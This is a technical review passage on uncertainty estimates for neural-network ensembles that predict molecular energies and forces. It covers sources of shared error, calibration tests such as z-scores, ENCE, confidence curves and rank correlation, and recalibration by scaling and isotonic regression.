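For the spread to rank molecules well, the shared error must either be small or grow with the variance between runs. That variance must also differ between molecules by more than the severalfold scatter that comes from having only five members. A single scaling factor can also correct the size of all the uncertainties if the shared error is the same multiple $c$ of $v$ for every molecule, because the expected squared error is then $(c^2+1/M)\,v^2$. If $c$ differs between kinds of molecule, a single factor will be too large for some and too small for others.

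These conditions can fail even with plenty of data. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Mehdi, Cho and Isayev, 2026) compared spread and error for an ensemble of four networks on 3.76 million molecules that none of them had trained on. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.229. The paper attributes this to the networks making correlated mistakes on types of molecules that are poorly represented in the training data. That is probably part of the reason, but a spread calculated from only four predictions is also very noisy. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach a correlation of 1, because a prediction with a wide range of possible errors can be accurate by luck.

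### Where shared error comes from

To estimate how much of the error is shared, Heid and colleagues use the members' means and standard deviations to infer the error that a very large ensemble would have. In such an ensemble $v^2/M$ vanishes, so the remaining error is shared error or noise. They make this estimate for each molecule and average it over the dataset. But the estimate requires the molecule's reference energy, so it can't reveal a large shared error before that energy is known.

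The members' common training data is an obvious cause of shared error. QM9 contains no peroxides, so all five networks may extend the same wrong pattern to them. Tolloso and colleagues point out that members trained on the same data can reveal only the variation due to random starts and data order. Their spread therefore doesn't include error from the particular choice of training molecules, though a different sample might have shifted all the predictions together. Training each member on a different subset turns some of this shared error into spread, but it can't reveal a gap in the whole dataset.

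A shared architecture has a similar effect. Krogh and Vedelsby note that strongly biased networks learn very similar functions, so they agree even far from the training data. For example, five networks with an averaging readout would all tend to fail on molecules much smaller than those in training. Missing input causes the same problem, as with SchNet's errors on triplets. Dai and colleagues also count the choice of hyperparameters, such as the number of message-passing steps, as a source of model uncertainty, but the members of Busk and colleagues' ensemble share these settings too.

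One of the settings is the cutoff distance of 5 Å. Within a QM9 molecule it does little harm, because information can travel between distant atoms through the atoms in between. But when two water molecules are 6 Å apart, no connection joins them, so every member predicts exactly the sum of the two molecules' separate energies. A simple estimate from water's dipole moment puts their attraction at about 0.02 eV in the most favourable orientation. Since every member predicts zero attraction, disagreement between members cannot reveal this error.

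Ensemble members also share an error when the test labels come from a different level of theory than the training labels, as with QM9 and PC9, because all members are trained to reproduce the same level of theory. They also share DFT's own error when the goal is to predict experiments. *Errors that matter* (2026) addresses this by combining the machine-learning model's uncertainty with an ensemble of DFT functionals calibrated on experiments. The functional then varies between members, so the spread includes the effect of that choice.

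### When the uncertainty vanishes and the error stays

Researchers have mathematically analyzed errors due to the model itself in interatomic potentials, which are models that supply energies and forces for simulations of moving atoms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as misspecified if no single choice of its parameters can reproduce all the training data exactly.

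The simplest example is fitting one constant to data that are half 0s and half 1s. The best constant is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 at every point. Its standard error is $0.5/\sqrt N$, which is 0.05 for 100 data points and 0.0005 for a million. More data determines the constant more precisely but doesn't improve its predictions.

Bayesian regression gives a probability distribution over a model's parameters. In *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, Swinburne and Perez (2024) proved that when the data have almost no noise and far outnumber the parameters, this distribution narrows towards the best-fitting parameters, but the prediction error does not shrink to zero. When they fitted a quadratic curve to 100 points of a sine wave, even intervals of three standard deviations were much too narrow.

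Ensembles can fail in the same way. A linear model's squared-error loss normally has one minimum, so every training run on the same data ends at the same parameters and the spread is zero, however poor the fit. Perez and colleagues note that ensembles usually need a loss with several minima to produce an appreciable spread. Neural networks have such a loss. Busk and colleagues' networks are also outside the proof's large-data limit, because two layers that each turn 256 features into 256 others already have 131,072 weights, more than the number of training energies in QM9. The proof therefore shows only that a small parameter uncertainty is no evidence of a small error, not that the spread of these networks must vanish.

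To fix this, Swinburne and Perez base the parameter uncertainty on the model's training errors. For each training point, they consider all parameter choices that would predict it exactly, which they call its pointwise optimal parameter set (POPS). They prove that a distribution over parameters must give some probability to every POPS. Otherwise its generalisation error, a measure of how badly the predicted distribution matches the data, grows without limit as the noise goes to zero.

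The method then has three steps. From each set it picks the parameters that fit the rest of the data best, which gives one model per training point. It draws the smallest box in parameter space that contains all these models. Finally, it samples new models uniformly from the box and uses their range of predictions as the uncertainty. For a linear model, which predicts $\Theta\cdot F$ from features $F$, the first step needs no refitting:

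$$\Theta_i=\Theta^*+\frac{y_i-\Theta^*\!\cdot F_i}{F_i^{\top}AF_i}\,AF_i$$

Here $\Theta^*$ are the ordinary best-fit parameters, and $A$ is the inverse of the average of $FF^{\top}$ over the training data. Multiplying by $F_i$ confirms that the new model predicts $y_i$ exactly. In the example with the constant, each training point gives its own value, 0 or 1. The box is the interval from 0 to 1, and it doesn't shrink as more data are added.

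Perez and colleagues tested the method on a linear potential for tungsten trained on 129,853 energies and force components. The range of predictions from 500 sampled models contained the DFT value for all but 2.1% of test energies and 3.3% of test forces. For properties outside the training data, the standard deviation was about right for the energies of defects inside the crystal, but about four times the actual error for surface energies. Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the sampled models may also be physically unreasonable, and let users impose physical constraints on all of them. Swinburne and Perez also applied POPS to a linear model based on counts of small bond patterns in about 50,000 QM9 molecules, and POPS predicted the distribution of test errors well.

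The formula above doesn't apply directly to a message-passing network, whose output isn't linear in its parameters. Perez and colleagues instead kept a trained network, MACE-MPA-0, fixed and fitted a linear correction to its energy errors, using the 256 features it computes for each atom. POPS then gave the uncertainty of the correction. They fitted the correction on half of a large materials database and tested it on the other half, where about 1% of the DFT energies fell outside the predicted range. But the network had trained on this database, so the test doesn't show how the method performs on unfamiliar materials.

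## How can one tell whether an uncertainty estimate is good?

We can check an uncertainty estimate only against errors on molecules outside the training data, whether the estimate comes from the spread, the learned variance or both. Each of these molecules has an error $E$ and an estimated uncertainty $u$, and every test compares errors with uncertainties across many molecules.

Experimental scientists have an international standard for uncertainties, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, as Frömbgen and colleagues note. Computational chemists had no common procedure for reporting or validating theirs when Pernot (2022) reviewed the field in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*. They test whether the uncertainties are the right size, rank the molecules correctly, and differ enough between molecules to be useful. An uncertainty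 estimate can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* compared uncertainty methods on solubility and redox potential using four measures, and no method did consistently well on all of them.

### The mean squared z-score

Most tests of size rest on a simple model, which Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, writes as

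$$E_i=u_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The stated uncertainty is then the standard deviation of the errors that could have occurred. It follows that the mean squared error should equal the mean squared uncertainty.

This comparison is easy but ignores which uncertainty belongs to which error. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, shuffled the correct uncertainties of 5,000 artificial data points at random. The ratio of the two means was still 0.98, although the uncertainties were now worthless. A better test first divides each error by its own uncertainty, which gives the z-score $Z_i=E_i/u_i$. For $T$ test molecules, the condition is

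$$\langle Z^2\rangle=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(\frac{E_i}{u_i}\right)^2=1$$

After the shuffling, the variance of the z-scores was 53.8 instead of 1, because some large errors now had tiny uncertainties.

A mean squared z-score of 4 means that the uncertainties are typically half the right size, and 0.25 that they are twice the right size. The target is 1 for any shape of error distribution, except when the uncertainty is the raw standard deviation of a small ensemble. With five members, the target is then about 2, and Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, accepts values from 1.7 to 2.4, depending on the shape of the distribution.

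A finite test set won't give exactly 1 even if the uncertainties are perfect. To see how much it varies by chance, we can draw many new test sets from the original one, with repeats, and recalculate the value for each. The uncertainties pass if the resulting 95% interval contains 1.

### Calibration curves and the negative log-likelihood

Busk and colleagues' ensemble gives a whole normal distribution for each energy, so we can test more than its width. For example, 90% of the DFT energies should lie below the predicted 90% quantile. For any probability $p$, the observed fraction is

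$$\eta_p=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big(y_i<q_{p,i}\big)$$

where $q_{p,i}$ is the predicted quantile for molecule $i$, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Plotting $\eta_p$ against $p$ gives the quantile calibration curve, which should follow the diagonal. The area between the curve and the diagonal is the miscalibration area.

This area can be large even if every uncertainty is the right size. With normally distributed errors, 68% fall within one standard deviation. With a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has more extreme values, 77% do. The calibration curve leaves the diagonal because the assumed shape of the error distribution is wrong. This problem is common. Pernot examined nine published sets of chemical and materials predictions, and the z-scores were close to normal in only one or two.

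The miscalibration area can also be close to zero when the uncertainties are wrong. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) simulated errors that were 25% too large for the molecules with low uncertainties and 20% too small for the rest. Each half had an area of 0.07, but the area for both halves together was almost zero. The same happened with real predictions of logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. Seven of their nine models had areas of at most 0.01, although the low uncertainties were too small and the high ones too large.

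The negative log-likelihood (NLL), which the networks minimise in training, can also be used to test their uncertainties. As Pernot points out, its first term, the squared error divided by the variance, is the squared z-score. This term averages 1 if the uncertainties have the right size, so the target NLL for a given set of uncertainties is $\frac12(1+\langle\ln u^2\rangle+\ln 2\pi)$. Checking the NLL against this target is therefore equivalent to checking that $\langle Z^2\rangle=1$.

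The likelihood is more useful for comparing two sets of uncertainties for the same predictions. It's a poor guide when the predictions also differ, because a more accurate model usually gets a lower value. When Rasmussen and colleagues raised the number of training molecules for logP from 1,000 to 150,000, the value fell from 1.42 to 1.11. But both values were about equally close to what the stated uncertainties implied, so the uncertainties had not clearly improved.

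### One uncertainty for every molecule

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of light and heavy molecules. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 eV for the light ones and 0.07 eV for the heavy ones. One method states exactly these uncertainties, while another states 0.05 eV for every molecule. The expected results are:

| | Correct uncertainties | 0.05 eV for all |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared z-score, all molecules | 1 | 1 |
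| Mean squared z-score, light molecules | 1 | 0.04 |
| Mean squared z-score, heavy molecules | 1 | 1.96 |
| NLL, without the constant | −3.13 | −2.50 |
| Average stated uncertainty (eV) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Dispersion (CV) | 0.75 | 0 |

The constant estimate passes the average test perfectly, but it does not help a user choose which molecules to recalculate with DFT. It is five times too large for the light molecules and too small for the heavy ones. Its likelihood score is also worse, but a user who saw only the −2.50, without the −3.13 to compare it with, would have no reason to suspect a problem.

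A constant uncertainty estimate can also produce a good calibration curve. Pernot took 1,000 artificial errors whose true uncertainty varied fivefold and gave every point the same intervals, based on the overall distribution of errors. The 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% intervals all contained the right share of errors on average, but the share was wrong within most groups of similar points.

We can detect uninformative uncertainties by looking at the average stated uncertainty, often called sharpness, a term from weather forecasting. Among methods whose uncertainties have the right size, a lower average is better. A low average alone doesn't show that the estimates are good, because any method can state small uncertainties.

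Dispersion shows how much the uncertainties differ between molecules. It is their standard deviation divided by their mean $\bar u$, known as the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CV}=\frac{1}{\bar u}\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}(u_i-\bar u)^2}$$

A CV of 0 means that all molecules have the same uncertainty. A high CV isn't necessarily good, because the differences may be random. If the predictions of five networks were normally distributed with the same true standard deviation for every molecule, the standard deviations calculated from them would still have a CV of about 0.36. So we also have to check whether the differences in uncertainty match differences in error.

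### Consistency and adaptivity

We can do this by applying the z-score test to groups of molecules instead of the whole test set. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* distinguishes two versions. Consistency means that the uncertainties have the right size at every level of stated uncertainty:

$$\langle Z^2\mid u=\sigma\rangle=1\quad\text{for every }\sigma>0$$

Adaptivity means that they have the right size for every value $x$ of an input feature $X$, such as molecular mass:

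$$\langle Z^2\mid X=x\rangle=1\quad\text{for every }x$$

The vertical bar limits the average to molecules with that uncertainty or that feature value.

The constant of 0.05 eV is consistent, because there is only one level of uncertainty and the mean squared z-score there is 1. It is not adaptive, because the mean squared z-score differs from 1 when light and heavy molecules are tested separately. Uncertainties can also be adaptive but inconsistent. Suppose the correct uncertainty is 0.05 eV for every molecule, but a method assigns 0.041 or 0.071 eV at random. The mean squared z-scores are then about 1.5 and 0.5 at the two levels, so the uncertainties are inconsistent. But the mean squared z-score is about 1 for both light and heavy molecules, so a test by mass doesn't reveal the problem.

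Calibration for every input would guarantee consistency, because the networks compute the uncertainty from the input. But nobody can test this, since each molecule has only one error. Researchers instead group the molecules by one feature at a time, and good calibration across mass doesn't guarantee good calibration across the number of rings. Molecular graphs have no single natural feature for grouping, so *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* uses the molecular mass and the fraction of heteroatoms, which are atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. The predicted energy is another option, but Pernot warns that it can create misleading patterns.

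Each group also needs enough molecules. The same work recommends at least 100 per group to estimate the interval around a mean squared z-score, and about 1,000 if extreme errors are common.

Small ensembles cause a further problem for tests of consistency. If we sort molecules by the spread of five networks' predictions, the group with the lowest spread includes many molecules on which the networks happened to agree. Errors in that group will look too large for their uncertainties, and errors in the group with the highest spread will look too small. For ensembles of fewer than 30 members, Pernot therefore recommends grouping by predicted value, despite the later warning. A learned variance reduces the problem.

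### ENCE and the number of bins

The most common single number for consistency is the expected normalised calibration error, ENCE, which Levi and colleagues introduced. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, describes the calculation. We sort the test molecules by stated uncertainty and divide them into $B$ bins. For each bin $b$ we calculate the root mean squared uncertainty, $\text{RMV}_b$ (for root mean variance), and the root mean squared error, $\text{RMSE}_b$. The ENCE is the average relative gap between them:

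$$\text{ENCE}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\text{RMV}_b-\text{RMSE}_b|}{\text{RMV}_b}$$

Here is an example with three bins of equal size, in which all molecules in a bin have the same uncertainty:

| Bin | RMV (eV) | RMSE (eV) | Relative gap | Mean squared z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | 0.010 | 0.012 | 20% | 1.44 |
| Medium | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0% | 1.00 |
| High uncertainty | 0.050 | 0.0375 | 25% | 0.56 |
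| Average | | | 15% | 1.00 |

The mean squared z-score is 1.00 because the errors in the first and last bins cancel. They don't cancel in the ENCE, which uses absolute values, but the ENCE doesn't show which uncertainties are too small and which are too large. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting each bin's RMSE against its RMV. Rasmussen and colleagues found this diagram more informative than the miscalibration area, the likelihood or the rank correlation. Neither the diagram nor the ENCE can expose a constant uncertainty, because all the molecules then belong in one bin, where the gap between RMSE and RMV is zero.

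Perfect uncertainties don't give an ENCE of zero either. In a bin of $k$ molecules with normally distributed errors, the RMSE differs by chance from its true value, with a relative standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2k}$. The ENCE averages the absolute values of these deviations, which gives $1/\sqrt{\pi k}$. Since $k=T/B$, perfect uncertainties lead to

$$\text{ENCE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{B}{\pi T}}$$

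With 5,000 test molecules, this is 2.5% for 10 bins, 4.8% for 36 and 8% for 100. In simulations, Pernot found the same growth with the square root of the number of bins, and a value of 5% for 36 bins. With only 500 test molecules, it is 8% even for 10 bins.

No fixed ENCE threshold therefore separates good uncertainty estimates from bad ones. An ENCE of 5% may be due to chance in one experiment and to miscalibration in another, and values are comparable only if they come from test sets of the same size and use the same bins. Large miscalibration is easier to recognise. For example, if all uncertainties are 25% too large, the ENCE stays near 20% for any reasonable number of bins.

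Pernot suggests calculating the ENCE for several numbers of bins $B$, plotting it against $\sqrt B$ and extending the line to zero bins. The uncertainties pass if the 95% interval for the intercept includes zero. The plot is often curved where $B$ is small, so *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises leaving out those points. It also advises keeping at least 30 molecules in each bin. Another option is to simulate the ENCE of perfect uncertainties, but the result depends strongly on the assumed shape of the error distribution.

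The boundaries of the bins also matter. Chemical datasets often have many very small variances, which would crowd into the first few bins if all bins were equally wide. Dai and colleagues suggest binning by the logarithm of the variance, though this changes nothing if each bin holds the same number of molecules. Some recalibration methods give several molecules the same variance, which makes the boundaries partly arbitrary. Binned tests of predicted probabilities have similar weaknesses. According to *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022), the choice of bins can matter greatly even with unlimited data.

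### A large uncertainty permits a small error

Someone choosing molecules for DFT calculations may care less about the size of the uncertainties than about how they rank the molecules. A small uncertainty should mean a small error, but a large uncertainty allows both large and small errors, so the molecule with the larger uncertainty need not have the larger error.

Suppose molecule A has an uncertainty of 0.01 eV and molecule B one of 0.03 eV, both exactly right, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. B has the larger absolute error if $3|\varepsilon_B|>|\varepsilon_A|$, that is, if the ratio $\varepsilon_A/\varepsilon_B$ lies between −3 and 3. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers follows a Cauchy distribution, so

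$$P\big(|E_B|>|E_A|\big)=\frac2\pi\arctan 3\approx 0.80$$

In about one case in five, the molecule with three times the uncertainty has the smaller error. The probability for other ratios is:

| Ratio of uncertainties | Chance that the more uncertain molecule has the larger error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 94% |

This limits the Spearman rank correlation, the most common measure of ranking. It replaces each uncertainty and each absolute error by its position in the sorted list. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between the two positions of molecule $i$, then

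$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{T(T^2-1)}$$

A modest rank correlation between uncertainties and the size of the errors does not prove that the uncertainties are wrong. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated correct uncertainties by drawing each error at random from a distribution whose width matched the stated uncertainty. When the uncertainties ranged from near zero to a high maximum, the rank correlation was only 0.55. It fell to 0.31 when they kept only uncertainties within a threefold range, which they consider more typical of chemical data.

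### Confidence curves and their references

A confidence curve shows more directly what a user gains from the ranking. We remove the $k$ percent of molecules with the largest uncertainties and calculate the error of the rest:

$$c(k)=S\big(E\mid u<u_k\big)$$

$S$ is an average error, such as the mean absolute error or the RMSE, and $u_k$ is the uncertainty cutoff. If the ranking is useful, the curve falls steadily as $k$ grows. In the example with light and heavy molecules, the RMSE starts at 0.05 eV. Removing the more uncertain half leaves the light molecules, whose RMSE is 0.01 eV. With the constant uncertainty, we would have to remove molecules at random, and the RMSE would stay near 0.05 eV.

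To judge how good a falling curve is, researchers often compare it with an "oracle", the curve we would get by removing the molecules with the largest *errors* first. In the example, removing half the molecules in this order would leave an RMSE of only about 0.007 eV. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, define the area between the two curves, called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), as

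$$\text{AUSE}=\int_0^1\frac{\text{MAE}_u(\alpha)-\text{MAE}_{\text{oracle}}(\alpha)}{\text{MAE}}\,d\alpha$$

where $\text{MAE}_u(\alpha)$ is the mean absolute error after removing the fraction $\alpha$ with the largest uncertainties, $\text{MAE}_{\text{oracle}}(\alpha)$ is the same for the oracle, and MAE is the error of the full test set.

The oracle is the wrong reference for judging uncertainties. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, points out that correctly sized uncertainties would give the oracle's ordering only if something like $E_i=\pm u_i$ held, with every error exactly as large as its stated uncertainty. Correct uncertainties can't meet this requirement because they describe a range of possible errors. In Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues' tests on artificial data, even the true noise distribution had an AUSE of 0.23 when the noise varied and 0.59 when it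 was constant. The oracle also depends only on the errors, so comparing a curve with the oracle can't show whether the uncertainties have the right size.

Pernot replaces the oracle with a probabilistic reference, which is the curve we would expect if the stated uncertainties were correct. For each molecule, we draw an artificial error from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $u_i$, and then calculate the confidence curve of these errors. We repeat this about 500 times, using the average of the curves as the reference and their middle 95% as a band around it. If the real curve lies above the reference, the errors are larger than the uncertainties imply, while a curve below it means the uncertainties are too large.

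Pernot recommends the RMSE for this comparison because the reference is then practically the root mean squared uncertainty of the remaining molecules, whatever the shape of the error distribution. With the mean absolute error, the reference depends on that shape. The width of the band depends on it with either measure, which matters when the real curve runs close to the band's edge.

The distance between the two curves, unlike the AUSE, has a threshold:

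$$D=\sum_{k=0}^{99}\big|c(k)-c_{\text{ref}}(k)\big|$$

The threshold is the value that 95% of the simulated curves stay below. Pernot applied this to 2,040 machine-learning predictions from a materials dataset. The uncertainties were about $\sqrt2$ times too large, and the distance was 9.5, far above the threshold of 1.1. Dividing the uncertainties by $\sqrt2$ reduced the distance to 0.77, just below the new threshold of 0.83. The division didn't change the order of the predictions, so the confidence curve and its distance from the oracle stayed the same.

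### The dispute over Spearman correlation

Researchers disagree about whether the rank correlation is worth reporting. Rasmussen and colleagues note that Tynes and colleagues took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as a sign that their uncertainties were useful, while Greenman and colleagues took 0.52 as a reason not to trust the ranking.

Rasmussen and colleagues want to keep the measure but add a simulated reference, which works like Pernot's. They draw artificial errors from the stated uncertainties and calculate the rank correlation that correct uncertainties would give. They tried this on two methods that predict how much energy it takes to remove an electron from metal complexes. The first method had a rank correlation of 0.41 against a reference of 0.56, and the second had 0.22 against 0.27. The references had standard deviations of about 0.05. The second method came closer to its reference,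 even though its rank correlation was lower. The first had greatly overestimated its large uncertainties, but it may still have ranked its predictions better, since overestimating the large uncertainties doesn't change their order.

Pernot objects that the simulated value changes with the assumed shape of the error distribution, which is usually unknown. When the shape is unknown, one can only check that the correlation is positive, and comparing values between datasets makes little sense. Pernot recommends the confidence curve with the RMSE instead.

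Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues go further and advise against using Spearman's rank correlation at all. They prefer the AUSE, which relies on the oracle that Pernot rejects. Their evidence against the rank correlation is also weak. On artificial data whose noise varied between zero and a maximum, they report a correlation of only 0.03 for the true noise distribution. But where the noise is almost zero, the errors must be almost zero too, so the correlation should be clearly positive. The low value most likely comes from a mistake in the calculation.

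The objections are strongest for comparisons between datasets. If two methods assign different uncertainties to the same predictions, both are ranking the same errors, so the higher correlation does indicate the better ranking. A single correlation is hard to interpret on its own. The 0.229 that Mehdi and colleagues found for their four networks could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how widely the stated uncertainties varied.

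The choice of test data can change the value just as much. Rasmussen and colleagues trained a model on noisy points of the curve $y=x^3$ between −4 and 4. The rank correlation was 0.05 on test points from the same interval. With the same model, it rose to 0.65 when they extended the test range to between −6 and 6, so that a third of the points lay outside the training interval. The simulated references were 0.27 for the narrower range and 0.65 for the wider one. The model's uncertainty estimates could therefore separate points inside the training interval from those outside it but could hardly rank the points inside, a weakness that is not visible from the 0.65 alone.

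## How are the raw uncertainties recalibrated?

Recalibration multiplies each variance by a scaling factor so that the stated uncertainties match the errors on held-out molecules, without changing the predicted energies. The correction can be large even for familiar molecules. Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, found that the raw uncertainties of Busk and colleagues' QM9 ensemble had a mean squared z-score of 0.31 on the validation molecules, so they were about 1.8 times too large.

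### Why training leaves the size wrong

Averaging makes the ensemble more accurate, which leaves its total variance too large, while overfitting makes the learned variance too small. On QM9, averaging evidently had the larger effect. Even without these effects, training would not ensure that the total variance is the right size, because no step compares it with the ensemble's errors. Each member fits its own variance to its own errors, and the spread among the members' predictions appears only after training.

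The correction therefore has to be fitted to a calibration set of held-out molecules. Errors on the training molecules are too small, and using the test molecules would mean judging the uncertainties by the same errors used to correct them. Busk and colleagues used their 10,000 validation molecules, although they had already used these to decide when to stop training. This reuse could make the errors look slightly too small, but the effect must have been negligible, because Pernot found almost the same mean squared z-score on the test set (0.32).

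### One factor for all molecules

The simplest method multiplies every variance by the same factor $s^2$, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. Replacing $u_i^2$ by $s^2u_i^2$ gives

$$\text{NLL}(s^2)=\frac12\left(\frac{\langle Z^2\rangle}{s^2}+\ln s^2+\langle\ln u^2\rangle+\ln 2\pi\right)$$

where $\langle Z^2\rangle$ is the mean squared z-score of the raw uncertainties. Only the first two terms depend on $s^2$. Setting their derivative to zero gives

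$$-\frac{\langle Z^2\rangle}{s^4}+\frac{1}{s^2}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad s^2=\langle Z^2\rangle$$

So the best factor is the mean squared z-score, which becomes exactly 1 on the calibration set after the correction. With the QM9 factor of 0.31, a total variance of 0.0003 eV² would become 0.000093 eV², and the uncertainty would fall from 0.017 to 0.0096 eV.

For ensembles that use only the spread, we can get the same result by moving each member's prediction towards or away from the mean:

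$$\mu_m^{\text{new}}=\mu_*+s\,(\mu_m-\mu_*)$$

*A deep learning model for chemical shieldings in molecular organic solids* (2025) uses this form because it simplifies later calculations. We can get the uncertainty of a quantity derived from the predictions by calculating that quantity with each rescaled member and taking the spread of the results. The paper's scaling factors were close to 1. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) also reports factors close to 1 for ensembles whose members share most of their weights and train together on the likelihood. This makes sense, since the loss directly compares the spread with the ensemble's errors.

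Multiplying every uncertainty by a single factor was not enough to recalibrate Busk and colleagues' ensemble. Pernot found that the mean squared z-score increased with the stated uncertainty, so a factor of 0.31 would leave the small uncertainties too large and the largest ones too small. *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) instead fits a straight line, with a slope and an intercept, to the binned errors of about 25,000 catalyst structures. On QM9, where the small uncertainties need the strongest reduction, the intercept would have to be negative, which could push the smallest uncertainties below zero.

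### Isotonic regression

Busk and colleagues got better results with isotonic regression, which assumes only that a larger raw variance should never lead to a smaller recalibrated one. It looks for the non-decreasing function $f$ that comes closest to the squared errors on the calibration set:

$$\min_f\sum_i\big(E_i^2-f(u_i^2)\big)^2\quad\text{with } f \text{ non-decreasing}$$

The scaling factor for molecule $i$ is then $f(u_i^2)/u_i^2$.

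An algorithm called pool adjacent violators finds the solution. Suppose that four calibration molecules, sorted by raw variance, have squared errors of 1, 4, 2 and 9 (in units of 10⁻⁴ eV²). The step from 1 to 4 is allowed. The step from 4 to 2 goes down, so the algorithm replaces both numbers by their average, 3. If this average were below the preceding value, the algorithm would pool that value too, but 3 is above 1. The final 9 is above 3, so the result is 1, 3, 3, 9:

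| Raw variance | Squared error | Recalibrated variance | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 1.125 |

As the raw variance increases, the recalibrated variance never decreases, although the scaling factor can. Within each step, the recalibrated variance is the average squared error, so the mean squared z-score there is 1 on the calibration set. The first and last steps in the example each depend on one molecule and reproduce its squared error. The steps at the two ends often depend on few molecules in large datasets too. The calibration set has no data beyond its largest raw variance. One common choice is to extend the last step, which gives a molecule with a far larger spread the same uncertainty as the calibration molecules in that step.

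On the QM9 test set, the factors for U₀ averaged 0.2965 with a standard deviation of 0.5346. If all factors lay between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could be at most 0.46 with this average. So isotonic regression must have increased some uncertainties, although it reduced most.

Other groups apply isotonic regression to quantiles. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) explains that the fitted function converts predicted probabilities into corrected ones. For example, if 97% of the DFT energies lie below the predicted 90% quantile, the function maps 90% to 97%. This can correct a wrongly assumed error distribution, but the result is generally no longer normal, whereas Busk and colleagues' version preserves normality because it changes only the width.

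### Thousands of molecules with the same uncertainty

Pooling gives many molecules the same uncertainty. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* reports only 138 distinct values for the 13,885 molecules in Busk and colleagues' QM9 test set. Just 51 of these values cover 13,798 molecules, and about 1,500 molecules share the most common value. The other 87 values belong to one molecule each, probably because the software interpolates between neighbouring steps.

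The ENCE depends on how molecules with tied uncertainties are ordered. With 50 bins, each holds about 278 molecules, so the largest tied group fills about five bins, and the uncertainties don't determine which molecule belongs in which. In the dataset's original order, the ENCE was 0.063. When Pernot sorted the molecules within each tie by the size of their errors, it rose to 0.33, because some bins then held a group's smallest errors and others its largest, all with the same stated uncertainty. With 15 bins, the same sorting raised the ENCE from 0.05 to 0.13.

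This worst case is unlikely to arise by accident. Over 250 random orderings, the ENCE with 50 bins averaged 0.064, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. But the order can still change the result of a pass-or-fail test. When Pernot extended the ENCE to zero bins, the data failed the test for perfect calibration in their original order but passed in about 8% of the random orders.

As a remedy, Pernot proposes centred isotonic regression, which assigns each pooled value to the centre of its group and draws straight lines between the centres. In the example, it places the value 3 at a raw variance of 5.5, halfway between 5 and 6. Interpolation then gives recalibrated variances of 1, 2.7, 4.2 and 9, which removes the tie. The average rises from 4 to 4.2, so it no longer exactly matches the average squared error.

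### Energies and forces

Busk, Schmidt and colleagues extended the method to forces, which determine how atoms move in a simulation. A force has three components, but each network outputs only one force variance per atom and applies it to all three. The researchers also average the spread of the forces over the three directions. They then recalibrate the total variances of energies and forces by isotonic regression. For ensembles of five networks trained with the likelihood loss on both quantities, the ENCE with 15 bins changed as follows:

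| Dataset | Quantity | ENCE before | ENCE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x | Energy | 0.2650 | 0.0600 |
| ANI-1x | Forces | 0.2964 | 0.0093 |
| Transition1x | Energy | 0.3339 | 0.0906 |
| Transition1x | Forces | 0.4502 | 0.0645 |

The researchers also trained ensembles on squared error alone, without a learned variance, and recalibrated their spread. On ANI-1x, these did somewhat worse than the likelihood-trained ensembles, with an ENCE of 0.077 for energies and 0.024 for forces. On Transition1x, the ENCE was also worse for energies (0.114) but better for forces (0.029). Isotonic regression can thus give the spread roughly the right size without a learned variance. The comparison on Transition1x is not quite fair to the likelihood loss, though, because longer training led to severe overfitting and the researchers stopped when the loss was still half squared error.

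After recalibration, the uncertainties for the Transition1x energies were still too small for low-energy structures and too large for high-energy ones. Busk, Schmidt and colleagues suspect this is because they split the data by chemical formula, which gave the training, validation and test sets different ranges of energy. A recalibration function whose only input is the uncertainty can't correct this, since it applies the same factor to a low-energy and a high-energy structure with the same raw variance. The researchers suggest adding the predicted energy as an input.

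### Why the ranking stays the same

Recalibration by a single positive factor or by isotonic regression calculates the new variance from the old one and nothing else. If the function $f$ is strictly increasing, then

$$u_A^2<u_B^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f(u_A^2)<f(u_B^2)$$

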